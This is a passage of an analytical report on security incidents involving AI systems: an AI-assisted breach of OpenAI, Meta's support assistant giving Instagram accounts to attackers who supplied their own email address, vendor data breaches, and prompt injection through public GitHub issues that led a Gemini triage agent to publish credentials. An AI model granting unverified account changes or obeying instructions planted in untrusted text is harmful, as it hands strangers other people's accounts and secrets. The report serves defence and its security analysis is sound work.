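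The researchers chose OpenAI as a target, saw that its forum might lead to something more valuable, and decided to attack a component instead of Discourse's own code. Claude's exploit gave them access to a forum server, but they found the login flaw themselves, and everything they reached afterwards depended on it. Headlines that credit Claude with the breach leave out that flaw, the part of the attack that mattered most to OpenAI.

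*Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the team spent less than $3,000 on AI models. That figure excludes the researchers' time, their earlier study of OpenAI and the years they spent developing their skills, so a beginner with $3,000 could not have counted on the same result. But the sum is trivial for a criminal group or an intelligence service that already employs people with those skills. Defenders can no longer rely much on attackers deciding that an obscure flaw in a forum's image processing is not worth the effort to exploit.

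The division of labour in July may not last, either. Brockman argues that AI is making it easier to find "forgotten permissions" as well as software bugs, and an overly powerful forum token is much more like a forgotten permission than a bug. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had already combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials, and no person had planned their route.

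## Meta's AI support assistant and the Instagram account takeovers

Two months before Hacktron's researchers entered OpenAI employees' accounts, other attackers were taking over Instagram accounts with much less effort. They told Meta's AI support assistant that the accounts were theirs, and it helped them get in. Meta, which owns Instagram and also develops AI models, had enabled the assistant to help people who couldn't log in.

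### What the assistant could do

Meta had trouble with account support long before it used AI to provide it. In 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to the company about hijacked accounts. Their national association, NAAG, noted that users who struggled to get help from Meta were turning to attorneys general instead.

Meta responded with automation. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced a central support hub and credited AI with making hacked accounts easier to recover. In March 2026, the company released its AI support assistant wherever the Meta AI chatbot was available. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and usually reply in under five seconds. On Facebook, it could reset passwords and update profile settings on request, and the same functions were due on Instagram later.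 Meta had also begun to let it help people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. Meta's undated product page *Customer support* lists changing contact information as another of the assistant's functions.

Helping people who can't log in is much riskier than helping those who can. A logged-in user has already shown a right to change the account's settings, so the assistant only makes changes the user could have made by hand. To help someone who is locked out and hasn't yet shown that right, the assistant needs some power of its own over the account.

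Attackers abused a tool that Meta calls High Touch Support in its legal notices and describes as an "AI-assisted account recovery system for Instagram". Press reports call it the Meta AI support assistant. These are probably two names for one service, or for two parts of it. Either way, an AI tool was acting on Instagram accounts by mid-April.

### Where the confirmation went

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method that the attackers published. An attacker asks the assistant to attach a new email address to an account, and the assistant sends a one-time code to that address. With the code, the attacker can reset the password, log in and lock the owner out.

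Entering the code proved only that the requester could read email sent to an address they had just supplied. This check is reasonable when a logged-in owner adds a second address, because it catches typing errors. It is no evidence that the requester owns the account, because an attacker can supply their own address.

Out-of-band verification depends on the requester not choosing where the code is sent, but here the requester chose the address. If the code had gone to the address already on file, an attacker would have had to break into that mailbox first, and the unexpected code would have warned the owner.

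Anyone can click "forgot password" on a stranger's account, which is harmless by itself because it only sends an email to the owner. Starting a reset through Meta's assistant was dangerous because the assistant also accepted a new destination for the confirmation.

Meta may also have relied on weaker evidence of ownership. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*, the assistant seems to have taken the requester's location into account, and the attackers faked it. In March, Meta had described an AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. An attacker who appears to be in the owner's home town doesn't trigger the first signal.

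### How many accounts, and for how long?

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 Maine residents. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a similar letter that Meta sent to Nebraska, reports 37 affected users there. It explains that Meta counted users if someone had reset their password through the tool, an outsider had probably entered the account, and they had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone.

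Meta calls its figure an upper bound, because some of those users may have used the tool to get back into their own accounts. SecurityWeek interprets Meta's filing in Maine the same way. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, instead presents the figure as a minimum, "at least 20,225".

Maine's listing doesn't specify whether the total covers the United States or the world. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population but only 0.3% of the affected accounts. Two small states may not be typical, but the gap suggests that many of the accounts belonged to people outside the United States.

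The same listing dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Other accounts of the timing differ:

- Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* places the attack on the weekend of 30–31 May.
- Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) has attackers using the method over "the past few months".
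- Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, writes that the flaw had existed for several months, citing Telegram messages that the news site 404 Media had reviewed.
- Quartz (2026), also relying on 404 Media, dates the first talk of the flaw on Telegram to March.

These dates are mostly consistent. People could have discussed the flaw in March before anyone used it in April, and the best-known accounts were taken over on the last weekend of May, when instructions spread widely. Meta's start date is the best available because the company can search its own records, but it may only be the date of the earliest reset that Meta could identify as suspicious. Meta discovered the problem the same day word of it spread across Telegram, after about six weeks in which its monitoring had not stopped it.

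During that weekend, attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of John Bentivegna, the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the hack of the Obama account but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy, and boasted of taking names with a combined resale value of more than $500,000.

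Anyone who got into an account could have read its private messages and seen the owner's contact details, date of birth and linked services. Meta told Nebraska that it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at.

### Did two-factor authentication protect accounts?

Meta says that after resetting a password, an attacker could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The attackers who released the video also said their method failed on every account that had it. Krebs on Security concluded that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

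Tangermann reports the opposite, that changing the email address let the attackers complete two-factor authentication themselves. That could have happened if Instagram accepted an emailed code as the second factor, but Tangermann may mean the code that confirmed the reset.

Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* gives a more specific report. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, reported losing a secondary account with a four-letter username even though two-factor authentication was on. Wong is a credible witness to the loss, but account owners usually can't tell how a thief got in, and thieves have other ways of stealing valuable usernames.

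Two-factor authentication probably held in most cases. Attackers advertising a method have reason to exaggerate what it can do, yet these attackers admitted to a limit that Meta also described. Meta's total of 20,225 accounts can't confirm this, because it excludes accounts with two-factor authentication by definition and so would omit any that attackers did get into.

### Was the first fix complete?

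On Monday 1 June, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, said the company had resolved the issue. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reported that more users said on Tuesday that they had lost their accounts, and that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Android Authority relayed a claim from Telegram that Meta had removed the button leading to the assistant but left the underlying service accessible. Malwarebytes, citing a security blog, mentioned a new variant of the attack on 4 June.

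Meta's 5 June letter to Nebraska contradicts the claim about the button. Meta wrote that on the day it discovered the attack, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from service and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. If so, nobody could have used that route on Tuesday.

Some of the later reports may have other explanations. An owner may notice a theft days after it happens, and Meta was sending password reset messages that week, which users could easily have mistaken for another attack. The people claiming that the method still worked were selling stolen usernames. But Wong reported two new incidents after Meta's announcement, and Meta's letter doesn't address any of these reports. Only Meta's logs could show whether the route was fully closed.

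The letter shows that "resolved" meant Meta had switched the tool off. On 5 June, Meta still described fixing the missing check as something it would do before switching the tool back on.

### A bug, or the wrong job for a language model?

Meta blames a bug in ordinary code outside the support tool, which it wrote "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to Meta, the bug meant that the system did not properly verify that the address the requester gave matched the one on the account. This implies that the assistant was meant to pass the address to another program, which would compare it with the account record and end the request if they didn't match.

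Security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the fault lies in using a chatbot at all, because chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this work. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), he wrote that Meta had probably already blocked this particular tactic, but that there were many others, which "cannot be blocked as a class".

The evidence supports Meta on one point, that the attack didn't depend on manipulating the model. Experts told Reuters that AI systems handling account recovery remain vulnerable to prompt injection, but the video shows a plain request, with no instructions hidden in a document for the assistant to read. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), linking to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. He objected to connecting a support bot to a system that let it skip through the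 whole recovery process. A web form that accepted an email address and lacked the same check would have let attackers take over the same accounts.

But if the assistant was working as intended when it passed on a stranger's email address, as Meta says, the safety of any account without two-factor authentication depended largely on another program comparing that address with the one on the account. That check is easy to test by requesting a reset to a wrong address and seeing whether the link arrives. Either nobody ran that test through the assistant, or the bug appeared afterwards.

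Gergely Orosz, who writes a software engineering newsletter, blamed Instagram's priorities. In Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, he says engineers had strong incentives to use AI and none to work on security. Meta had recently laid off thousands of people and moved others to AI projects. These changes may help explain why nobody caught the error, but nobody has published evidence linking them to the bug.

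Meta's explanation also leaves out part of what the video shows. The company says a reset link went to an email address that didn't belong to the account, but in the video the assistant appears to add the new address to the account first. If an attacker can do that, the new address will pass any later check against the addresses on file. A complete fix has to protect changes to the account's email address as well as password resets.

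### Checks outside the model

Malwarebytes calls the assistant a "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that has more authority than its user and lets the user misuse that authority. One remedy is to make the program act with the user's authority instead of its own. Dan Q (2026), a blogger who reposted 404 Media's story, likewise suggested that a support chatbot should have only the access of the person talking to it.

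That isn't much access for someone who is locked out, but it is enough for the most common request. The assistant can still send a reset email to the address on file, because anyone can already do that from the login page.

A fixed check outside the model enforces this limit. The program that sends the reset link takes the address from the account record, and the assistant cannot give it a different one. An attacker could convince the assistant completely and still get nothing. This is safer than the comparison Meta describes because the requester never supplies an address, so there is no comparison for a programmer to leave out.

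Schneier rightly says that nobody can make a language model turn down every dishonest request, which is a reason to keep the final decision away from the model. An assistant can still explain the recovery process, find the right form and start a safe reset. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance made a similar point to Reuters, saying the concern is less the AI itself than the safeguards around what it is "authorized to do".

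Fixed checks that stop impostors also turn away some of the owners the assistant was meant to help. An owner may have lost access to the mailbox too, perhaps by changing jobs, or a thief may already have replaced the address on file. Someone then has to weigh other evidence, and Schneier's objection is strongest in these cases. That evidence may also be fake. According to Malwarebytes, when Instagram demanded stronger proof, attackers apparently made deepfake videos of the owners from pictures on their accounts.

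The company can slow such changes down by notifying every old address and phone number and waiting several days before the new address takes effect, so that the real owner has time to object. It can also have a person decide. That would help victims too, since users who had lost accounts complained to 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

Attackers trick human support staff into giving away accounts too, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, pointed out to Krebs on Security. The Next Web is therefore too generous to human agents when it argues that one would have verified the requester's identity before making the change. But a story that fools one support worker may fail with the next, while a method that works once on an AI assistant can work thousands of times, because the same assistant answers everyone, within seconds and at any hour.

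### User and developer accounts at a lab

Labs also have to help people who can't log in, and they can apply the same rule about destinations. A refund that can go only to the card the customer paid with is fairly safe to automate, because an impostor can't redirect it. A data export is much riskier. If a lab sends one to an address the requester has just supplied, an attacker can get years of someone's conversations without entering the account.

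Developer accounts need at least as much care. They contain API keys, which let a customer's software use a model, with the usage billed to the customer. A thief could run up a large bill, misuse the model under the customer's name, or disrupt a product that many other people rely on. In August 2026, about two months after the takeovers, Meta made another AI assistant the main route to support for its developers. *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support* (Lieberman, 2026) presents it as help with troubleshooting and compliance, and neither task requires the power to change who controls an account.

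The Instagram attackers' motives apply less to ChatGPT accounts, which have no rare usernames to sell and no audiences to address. A ChatGPT account is valuable for its conversations, its paid access and any other services the owner has connected. Attackers who want those would probably choose their victims more carefully, and a few quiet takeovers are harder to notice than a defaced White House account.

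The attackers are not reported to have reached any of Meta's internal systems. Krebs on Security relayed a security blog's report that they had not breached any back-end database. They took over individual customer accounts, which the assistant had power over. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well Meta protects its code or model weights.

An attacker who takes over a customer account can be closer to internal systems at a lab whose employees use the same product as the public. Hacktron's researchers reached OpenAI's code from an employee's ChatGPT account, and a support assistant that could hand over such an account might have given them an easier way in. A lab can close this route by excluding staff accounts from public recovery and sending employees to an internal help desk, which can check with a manager or meet them in person. The check that identifies staff accounts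 also has to run outside the model, or an attacker could tell the assistant that the account belongs to an ordinary customer.

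## Breaches at outside companies that handle support and feedback data

The Instagram attackers went through Meta's own assistant, but an attacker can also reach a company's users through its vendors, the outside suppliers that receive user data. Labs pay some vendors to staff support desks, some to measure how people use a website, and others to hire experts who judge a model's answers. If an intruder gets into one of these vendors, the lab can lose data even if its own defences work.

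Two breaches of this kind involved labs. A 2025 breach at the analytics company Mixpanel exposed details of OpenAI's users, and a 2026 breach hit Mercor, which supplies training data to several labs. Breaches involving Sumsub, Discord and Coinbase had no known connection to a lab, but the companies are useful comparisons because their support staff handled much the same messages, files and customer records as a lab's do.

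### OpenAI and Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel to measure activity on platform.openai.com, the website where developers manage their use of its models. Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November 2025, according to its statement *Our response to a recent security incident*. Mixpanel doesn't say who received the messages, but it reset all its employees' passwords afterwards, so the attackers were probably after staff logins.

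OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) gives a date one day later, 9 November, for when Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Both dates can be right if Mixpanel noticed the text messages first and the export the next day.

Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not give OpenAI a copy of the dataset until 25 November. By then the attacker had had the data for at least 16 days. OpenAI published its account on 26 November and began notifying users. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reports that Mixpanel disclosed the incident on a Thursday, which would make it 27 November. OpenAI could have issued a general warning sooner, but without the dataset it would have struggled to tell which users were affected.

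The dataset may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, account or organisation IDs, and the websites that referred them to OpenAI's site. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any chats, passwords, API keys, payment details, government IDs or login tokens. Without login tokens, the attacker couldn't use the data to enter accounts directly, the way Hacktron's researchers later did with tokens from the help forum.

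OpenAI first described the people affected as users of its API, which lets developers' software use its models. On 19 December it added that they included "a limited number of ChatGPT users" who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer website. OpenAI says it had already notified these people in November, along with everyone else affected.

The correction is still important because some people who had only asked for help with ChatGPT ended up in the records of Mixpanel, an analytics company, though OpenAI does not list the text of support tickets among the exposed data. Mixpanel did not run OpenAI's support desk, so a user who looked up OpenAI's support vendors would have had no reason to expect Mixpanel to hold their details. A lab that wants to know where its support data goes has to check every program on the pages where people ask for help.

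OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services and then stopped using it altogether. It began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised the standards they must meet. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had reached anything outside Mixpanel's systems. It didn't advise users to change their passwords or API keys, which seems right because the attacker had taken neither.

OpenAI stressed that this "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems". The intrusion did happen elsewhere, but users had given their details to OpenAI, which chose to send those details to Mixpanel.

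### Why names and email addresses matter

The Mixpanel data would help an attacker target phishing emails because it listed people who used OpenAI's services, many of them developers whose API keys are worth stealing. An attacker with a random list has to guess which recipients use OpenAI, and most people will ignore a warning about an account they don't have.

None of the other details is very sensitive by itself, but together they could make a false message more convincing. A customer who sees the correct organisation ID in an email may conclude that only OpenAI could have sent it. Knowing the customer's rough location and browser could also help an attacker write a believable security alert.

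An attacker could also use the same details to pose as the customer when contacting OpenAI's support desk. If support workers accept a name, an email address and an account ID as proof of identity, anyone with the dataset could pass the check. A lab should therefore not treat information it has shared with vendors as evidence that a person owns an account.

OpenAI reminded users that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. This is good advice because users can refuse any such request without having to judge whether it looks genuine, even when the sender seems to know a lot about them.

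### Three ways into a support desk

Sumsub verifies people's identities for other companies. In July 2024, someone gained access to an internal support environment by submitting a malicious attachment through the outside ticketing platform Sumsub used for support, according to its *Security Incident Update* (2026). SweetSpecter had tried a similar attack on OpenAI two months earlier, but by emailing staff directly. Sumsub found the intrusion only in January 2026, during a security review. The intruder reached mostly names, with some email addresses and phone numbers. Sumsub says they did not reach identity documents, biometric data or the systems that carry out its checks. If so, segmentation protected the most sensitive records. But Sumsub was reconstructing events from about 18 months earlier, so its findings depend on the logs it had kept. The *Security Notice* from Ndax, a cryptocurrency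 exchange that uses Sumsub, dates the discovery to 22 January and Sumsub's warning to its customers to 2 February, so until then the people affected had no reason to suspect that their contact details had been exposed.

In October 2025, the messaging service Discord disclosed that an intruder had breached an outside customer service provider, which the privacy software company Proton identifies as 5CA. According to the digital rights group EFF, the attackers accessed government IDs, selfies and other sensitive information belonging to roughly 70,000 users. Techdirt's *Another Day, Another Age Verification Data Breach* reports that the ID images came from users who had appealed a decision about their age. These users had sent a passport or driving licence as proof, and the appeals process put those images within reach of a support vendor. A support desk can accumulate identity documents in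 this way when users have no better place to send them. The intruder may also have taken names, email addresses, conversations with support staff and the last four digits of payment cards, though not passwords or full card numbers.

In May 2025, Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed a small group of overseas support agents to copy customer records from its support tools (Coinbase, 2025). Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number of customers affected in the tens of thousands. The records included names, addresses, account data and images of government IDs. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). They also demanded a $20 million ransom, which Coinbase refused to pay. The company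 instead offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked into sending money. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* (2025) reports that Coinbase expected to spend between $180 million and $400 million on the incident.

Bribery is harder to stop than a malicious attachment because a bribed agent logs in with a real account from the usual workplace, so mail filters, software updates and two-factor authentication don't help. The company can still limit what each agent sees, for example by showing a customer's record only while that customer has an open ticket, and by hiding ID images from agents who don't need them. It can also watch for agents who look up an unusual number of customers.

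Those limits would protect a lab less well against someone who wants one record than against someone who wants thousands. A ChatGPT user's conversations could be worth a large bribe if the user is a politician or a rival company's engineer, and a single lookup is easy to miss among a support agent's other lookups that day. The safest arrangement is for support agents to have no access to conversations unless the user shares them. OpenAI's arrangement with the support vendors for its business customers comes close to this.

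Outsiders other than support vendors may also see conversations. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that people at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If outside reviewers can read whole conversations, a lab has to consider that someone may try to bribe them too.

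### Mercor and the market for paid feedback

Labs also pay lawyers, doctors and engineers to write examples and judge a model's answers, because a thumbs-up from a casual user is weak evidence that a legal argument is sound or a diagnosis is correct. Mercor recruits these experts and pairs them with labs. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Meta was also a customer at the time of the breach.

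A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free tool that developers use to connect their software to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials from the systems that ran it. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts a product that the victims already trust and waits for them to install it. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Nobody is reported to have used a feedback channel to get into Mercor.

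Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded data. Mercor says it detected the activity quickly, although the access lasted about a week.

#### What the intruder took

The largest claims come from the hackers, an extortion gang called Lapsus$, which said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) uses court filings and the hackers' claims to break this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. Lapsus$ also published samples, which Nolan says appeared to include Slack data, internal ticketing information, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

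How Lapsus$ got the data is less clear. Researchers at the security company Wiz said TeamPCP had recently begun working with the gang, which could explain it. On that account, TeamPCP spread its code widely and someone then looked through the results for companies worth extorting, so the attackers may not have set out to steal from an AI company.

After finishing its investigation in June, Mercor (2026) reported that the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data, but it gave no number for that subset. In a lawsuit filed on 1 April, a plaintiff had put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000. The two descriptions are compatible, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million. The loss may be serious for those people, since the stolen data may include their Social Security numbers.

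Mercor also described the effect on customer information as very limited, because many customers run the work on their own platforms. This is plausible, since if experts do their tasks in a lab's system, the instructions and answers can stay there, and Mercor needs to know little more than who worked and for how long. But Mercor didn't say this was true of all customers, and it may still learn something about a project when its staff discuss what kind of expert the lab needs. Mercor shared its findings about each customer privately with that customer, so outsiders can't check how limited the loss was.

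#### What the data could reveal about training

In April, Nolan mentioned unconfirmed reports that the breach had compromised customers' datasets and information about their secret AI projects. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, gives more detail on what was at stake: how labs select data, how they tell people to label it, and how they plan training.

Experts need instructions to judge answers. The instructions may explain what counts as a good answer, which mistakes matter most, and how to score an answer that is partly right. A rival who read them could learn which skills a lab was trying to improve and what it had found worth paying for, then copy the approach without repeating the experiments behind it. Nobody has reported that the breach exposed model weights, so the loss would be more like the 2023 theft from OpenAI's internal forum than the theft of a model.

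The security company Halborn adds that knowing how a lab collects training data could help an attacker corrupt that data. This concern is reasonable if the stolen files contain such details. A list of the experts could also show someone who wanted to learn about a lab's next model, or influence it, whom to approach with a phishing email or a bribe.

The public evidence does not establish that any lab's training methods leaked. The Next Web sometimes writes as if they had, but in its more careful statements it says only that the breach "may have" exposed them. The samples show that the hackers probably had internal Mercor material, but not that they had the labs' instructions.

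#### How the labs responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and later ended it as part of a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI said in April that it was investigating but had not paused its projects. The Next Web reported that Google was also understood to be assessing the breach, and that Anthropic had not commented publicly on its exposure.

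In June, Mercor wrote that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us". This seems to conflict with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or meant only its remaining customers. In July, Dina reported that Mercor was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. Mercor lost a large customer over the breach, but the others seem to have stayed. The private findings may have reassured them, or they may have had few other places to find so many experts.

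Mercor says it has since audited the outside software it uses, begun changing its credentials regularly, and arranged round-the-clock monitoring. Regular changes shorten the time a stolen credential works. But no vendor can fully control the tools it installs. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release system published another compromised version, even though its developers had strengthened their security after March. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM's Jensen and Wang, examines why those improvements did not prevent it.

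### What the vendors held, and for how long

Whether a customer company could have prevented the loss depends on whether it had to share the data in the first place.

| Breach | Was a lab involved? | What the vendor held or could open | How long it had been there | Could the customer company have held it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Yes, OpenAI | Names, email addresses, rough locations, account IDs | Unclear; Mixpanel keeps records of activity for two or five years | Mostly, by sending random IDs instead of names and addresses |
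| Sumsub, 2024 | No | Names, some email addresses and phone numbers | Unclear; the intruder reached them in July 2024 | Only partly, because an identity check needs a name |
| Discord's support provider, 2025 | No | ID images, contact details, support messages | Unclear | Largely, by handling age appeals separately from other support |
| Coinbase's support agents, 2025 | No | Customer records and ID images in Coinbase's own tools | Unclear | Partly, by showing agents less |
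| Mercor, 2026 | Yes, several | Experts' personal data, perhaps details of labs' projects | Unclear; may include former contractors | Partly, by keeping tasks on the lab's own platform |

Mixpanel is the only one of these companies with a clear retention period. It deletes events, the records of what a user did on a website, after two years, according to its *GDPR Compliance*. For projects created before September 2025, the period is five years unless the customer changes its plan. OpenAI's project was probably one of those, since the breach came only two months later. Mixpanel keeps user profiles for as long as the customer subscribes, unless the customer deletes them. After a customer deletes a project, Mixpanel keeps the data for another 60 to 90 days.

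Mixpanel also states that customers control what they send, so OpenAI could have withheld the names and email addresses. An analytics company has to tell visitors apart to count how many developers open a page, but it can do that with a random number for each visitor. OpenAI would keep the list that links the numbers to people. An employee investigating one customer's problem would have to look up the number first, but someone who stole the data from Mixpanel would not have gotten any email addresses to write to.

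Data held by a vendor can be stolen by attackers who breach the vendor or by anyone who takes over a login at the customer company, and it can be used for extortion long after anyone needs it. In late 2025, a hacking group called ShinyHunters tried to extort Pornhub with what it said were more than 200 million records of paying users' searches and viewing, according to Security Affairs' *Pornhub targeted in extortion attempt following Mixpanel breach exposing user activity*. Mixpanel, the vendor, did not believe the records came from its November breach. It said that a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed them in 2023. If that is right, better security at Mixpanel in November would not have helped, because a copy was already elsewhere.

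In EFF's *The Worst Data Breaches of 2025*, Thorin Klosowski argues that companies should protect people by "asking less from us and storing it less". Discord could have stored less by deleting each ID image once it had decided the appeal. A support desk may need to record that a user proved their age, but it rarely needs to keep the ID itself. Discord has since planned to estimate most adults' ages automatically, so it should need fewer documents. Users it can't classify may still have to send an ID or a face scan to an outside company to avoid the restrictions on teenage accounts. EFF thinks the new system only reinforces its concerns.

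Vendors need some data to do their work, such as an address for a support worker to reply to or the answers an expert is grading. A lab can set a deletion date for this data when it signs the contract and check that the vendor keeps to it. It can also remove sensitive details from what users send. People reporting a fault sometimes attach a recording of their browser's traffic, which may contain a token that keeps them logged in. Software can remove these tokens before the file reaches a vendor. If it misses one, the lab can still cancel the token, which isn't possible with a stolen name or address.

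## AI agents that read public bug reports

The malicious code behind the Mercor breach came in a free tool that thousands of companies used. AI agents that sort public bug reports have given outsiders another way to tamper with such tools, and labs have run these agents in their own public repositories.

Anyone with a free GitHub account can open an issue, a public post that reports a bug or requests a feature. A popular project may receive more issues than the people who maintain its code have time to read. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that maintainers increasingly use AI to sort and label issues, summarise long threads and answer users' questions. The AI agent usually runs in a workflow, a series of automated steps that GitHub runs on a temporary computer in response to an event in the repository, such as someone opening an issue.

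Developers already used workflows to test code and publish new versions, so a workflow often holds tokens and API keys. That was fairly safe while each workflow followed fixed steps. An AI agent, however, chooses its next step partly from the text it reads, which in a public issue comes from a stranger. Meta's support assistant granted a false request, but prompt injection in a bug report can make an agent do a different task from the one it was given.

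### Text, secrets and the power to act

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a slightly broader version of this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

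- It processes text from people the company has no reason to trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. The rule works because, for a theft to succeed, the attacker has to get an instruction to the agent, the agent has to reach something valuable, and the result has to get out.

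| What the agent lacks | What an attacker can no longer do | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' text | Give the agent instructions directly | Slip text into something a trusted person wrote |
| Secrets and private data | Steal anything valuable through the agent | Make it post spam, wrong labels or harmful links |
| The power to act | Get secrets out or change the code | Mislead whoever reads the agent's summary |

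A triage agent has to read text from strangers, so a project must take away its access to secrets or its power to act, and preferably most of both. Meta calls its rule a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example if a user approves an action without reading the warning.

### Google's Gemini CLI repository

In early December 2025, the security company Aikido reported finding workflows that put the text of public posts straight into an AI agent's prompt and also gave the agent credentials and tools that could act on the repository. Aikido published the findings under the name PromptPwnd, and BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025), an advisory dated 6 December, passed on the warning.

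One of these workflows belonged to Google. A Gemini agent sorted new issues in the public repository of Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using Google's Gemini models. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token. It could also edit and comment on issues, so it had all three properties in Meta's rule.

Daelman tested the workflow in a private copy of the repository, using test credentials. A bug report with hidden instructions led the agent to publish two of those credentials in the issue's text. In the real repository, anyone could have read them.

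The test showed that the agent would leak secrets, but it did not expose any valid Google token, and nobody is reported to have used the flaw against Google. Daelman believes the Google Cloud token could have leaked in the same way. The token's permissions, which Daelman doesn't describe, would have determined what a thief could do with it.

Daelman reported the problem through Google's rewards programme for open-source software. Google fixed it within four days, although Daelman doesn't say what it changed.

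Aikido also says that the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. These companies had risky workflows, but that doesn't mean anyone broke into them. Daelman had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows, and others could be started only by people who already had special permissions. Aikido sells software that detects the pattern, so it has an interest in the problem looking widespread. CyberScoop relayed Daelman's claim to have the first evidence that prompt injection can affect real software projects. Elsewhere Daelman makes the more defensible claim that it is "one of the first verified instances".

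### Anthropic's own repositories

Anthropic offers an add-on that runs its coding agent, Claude Code, in GitHub workflows. By default, only people who can change a project's code can start the agent, and OpenAI's equivalent for Codex has a similar restriction. This is a good default, but a project that wants the agent to sort reports from the public has to switch it off, as Anthropic's own example triage workflow did.

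The protection also had a flaw, which *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains. RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, found that the add-on trusted any automated account, on the assumption that a project's administrators had installed it. But anyone can create such an account and use it to open an issue in a public repository.

Anthropic used the add-on to sort issues in its own repositories, including the one that holds the add-on's code. An attacker could have used a public issue to gain permission to change that code, and a malicious change would then have spread to every project that relied on it, including other Anthropic repositories. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* puts the number of projects that used the add-on in the thousands.

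RyotaK reported the hole on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic closed it four days later. The next day, RyotaK reported the risky triage settings, which took much longer to fix. Anthropic made several rounds of changes between February and April as RyotaK found ways around the earlier ones. It rated the flaws 7.8 on a ten-point severity scale and paid $4,800 in total. No one is known to have used them against Anthropic.

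RyotaK still advises projects not to let strangers start the agent, even with few permissions, saying the boundary around it is too fragile. The evidence for this is strong, since RyotaK alone had reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system.

Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic had isolated the tool the agent used to run commands, but not the tool it used to read files. The file-reading tool could therefore open a file containing an API key that the command tool couldn't reach. Anthropic blocked this on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

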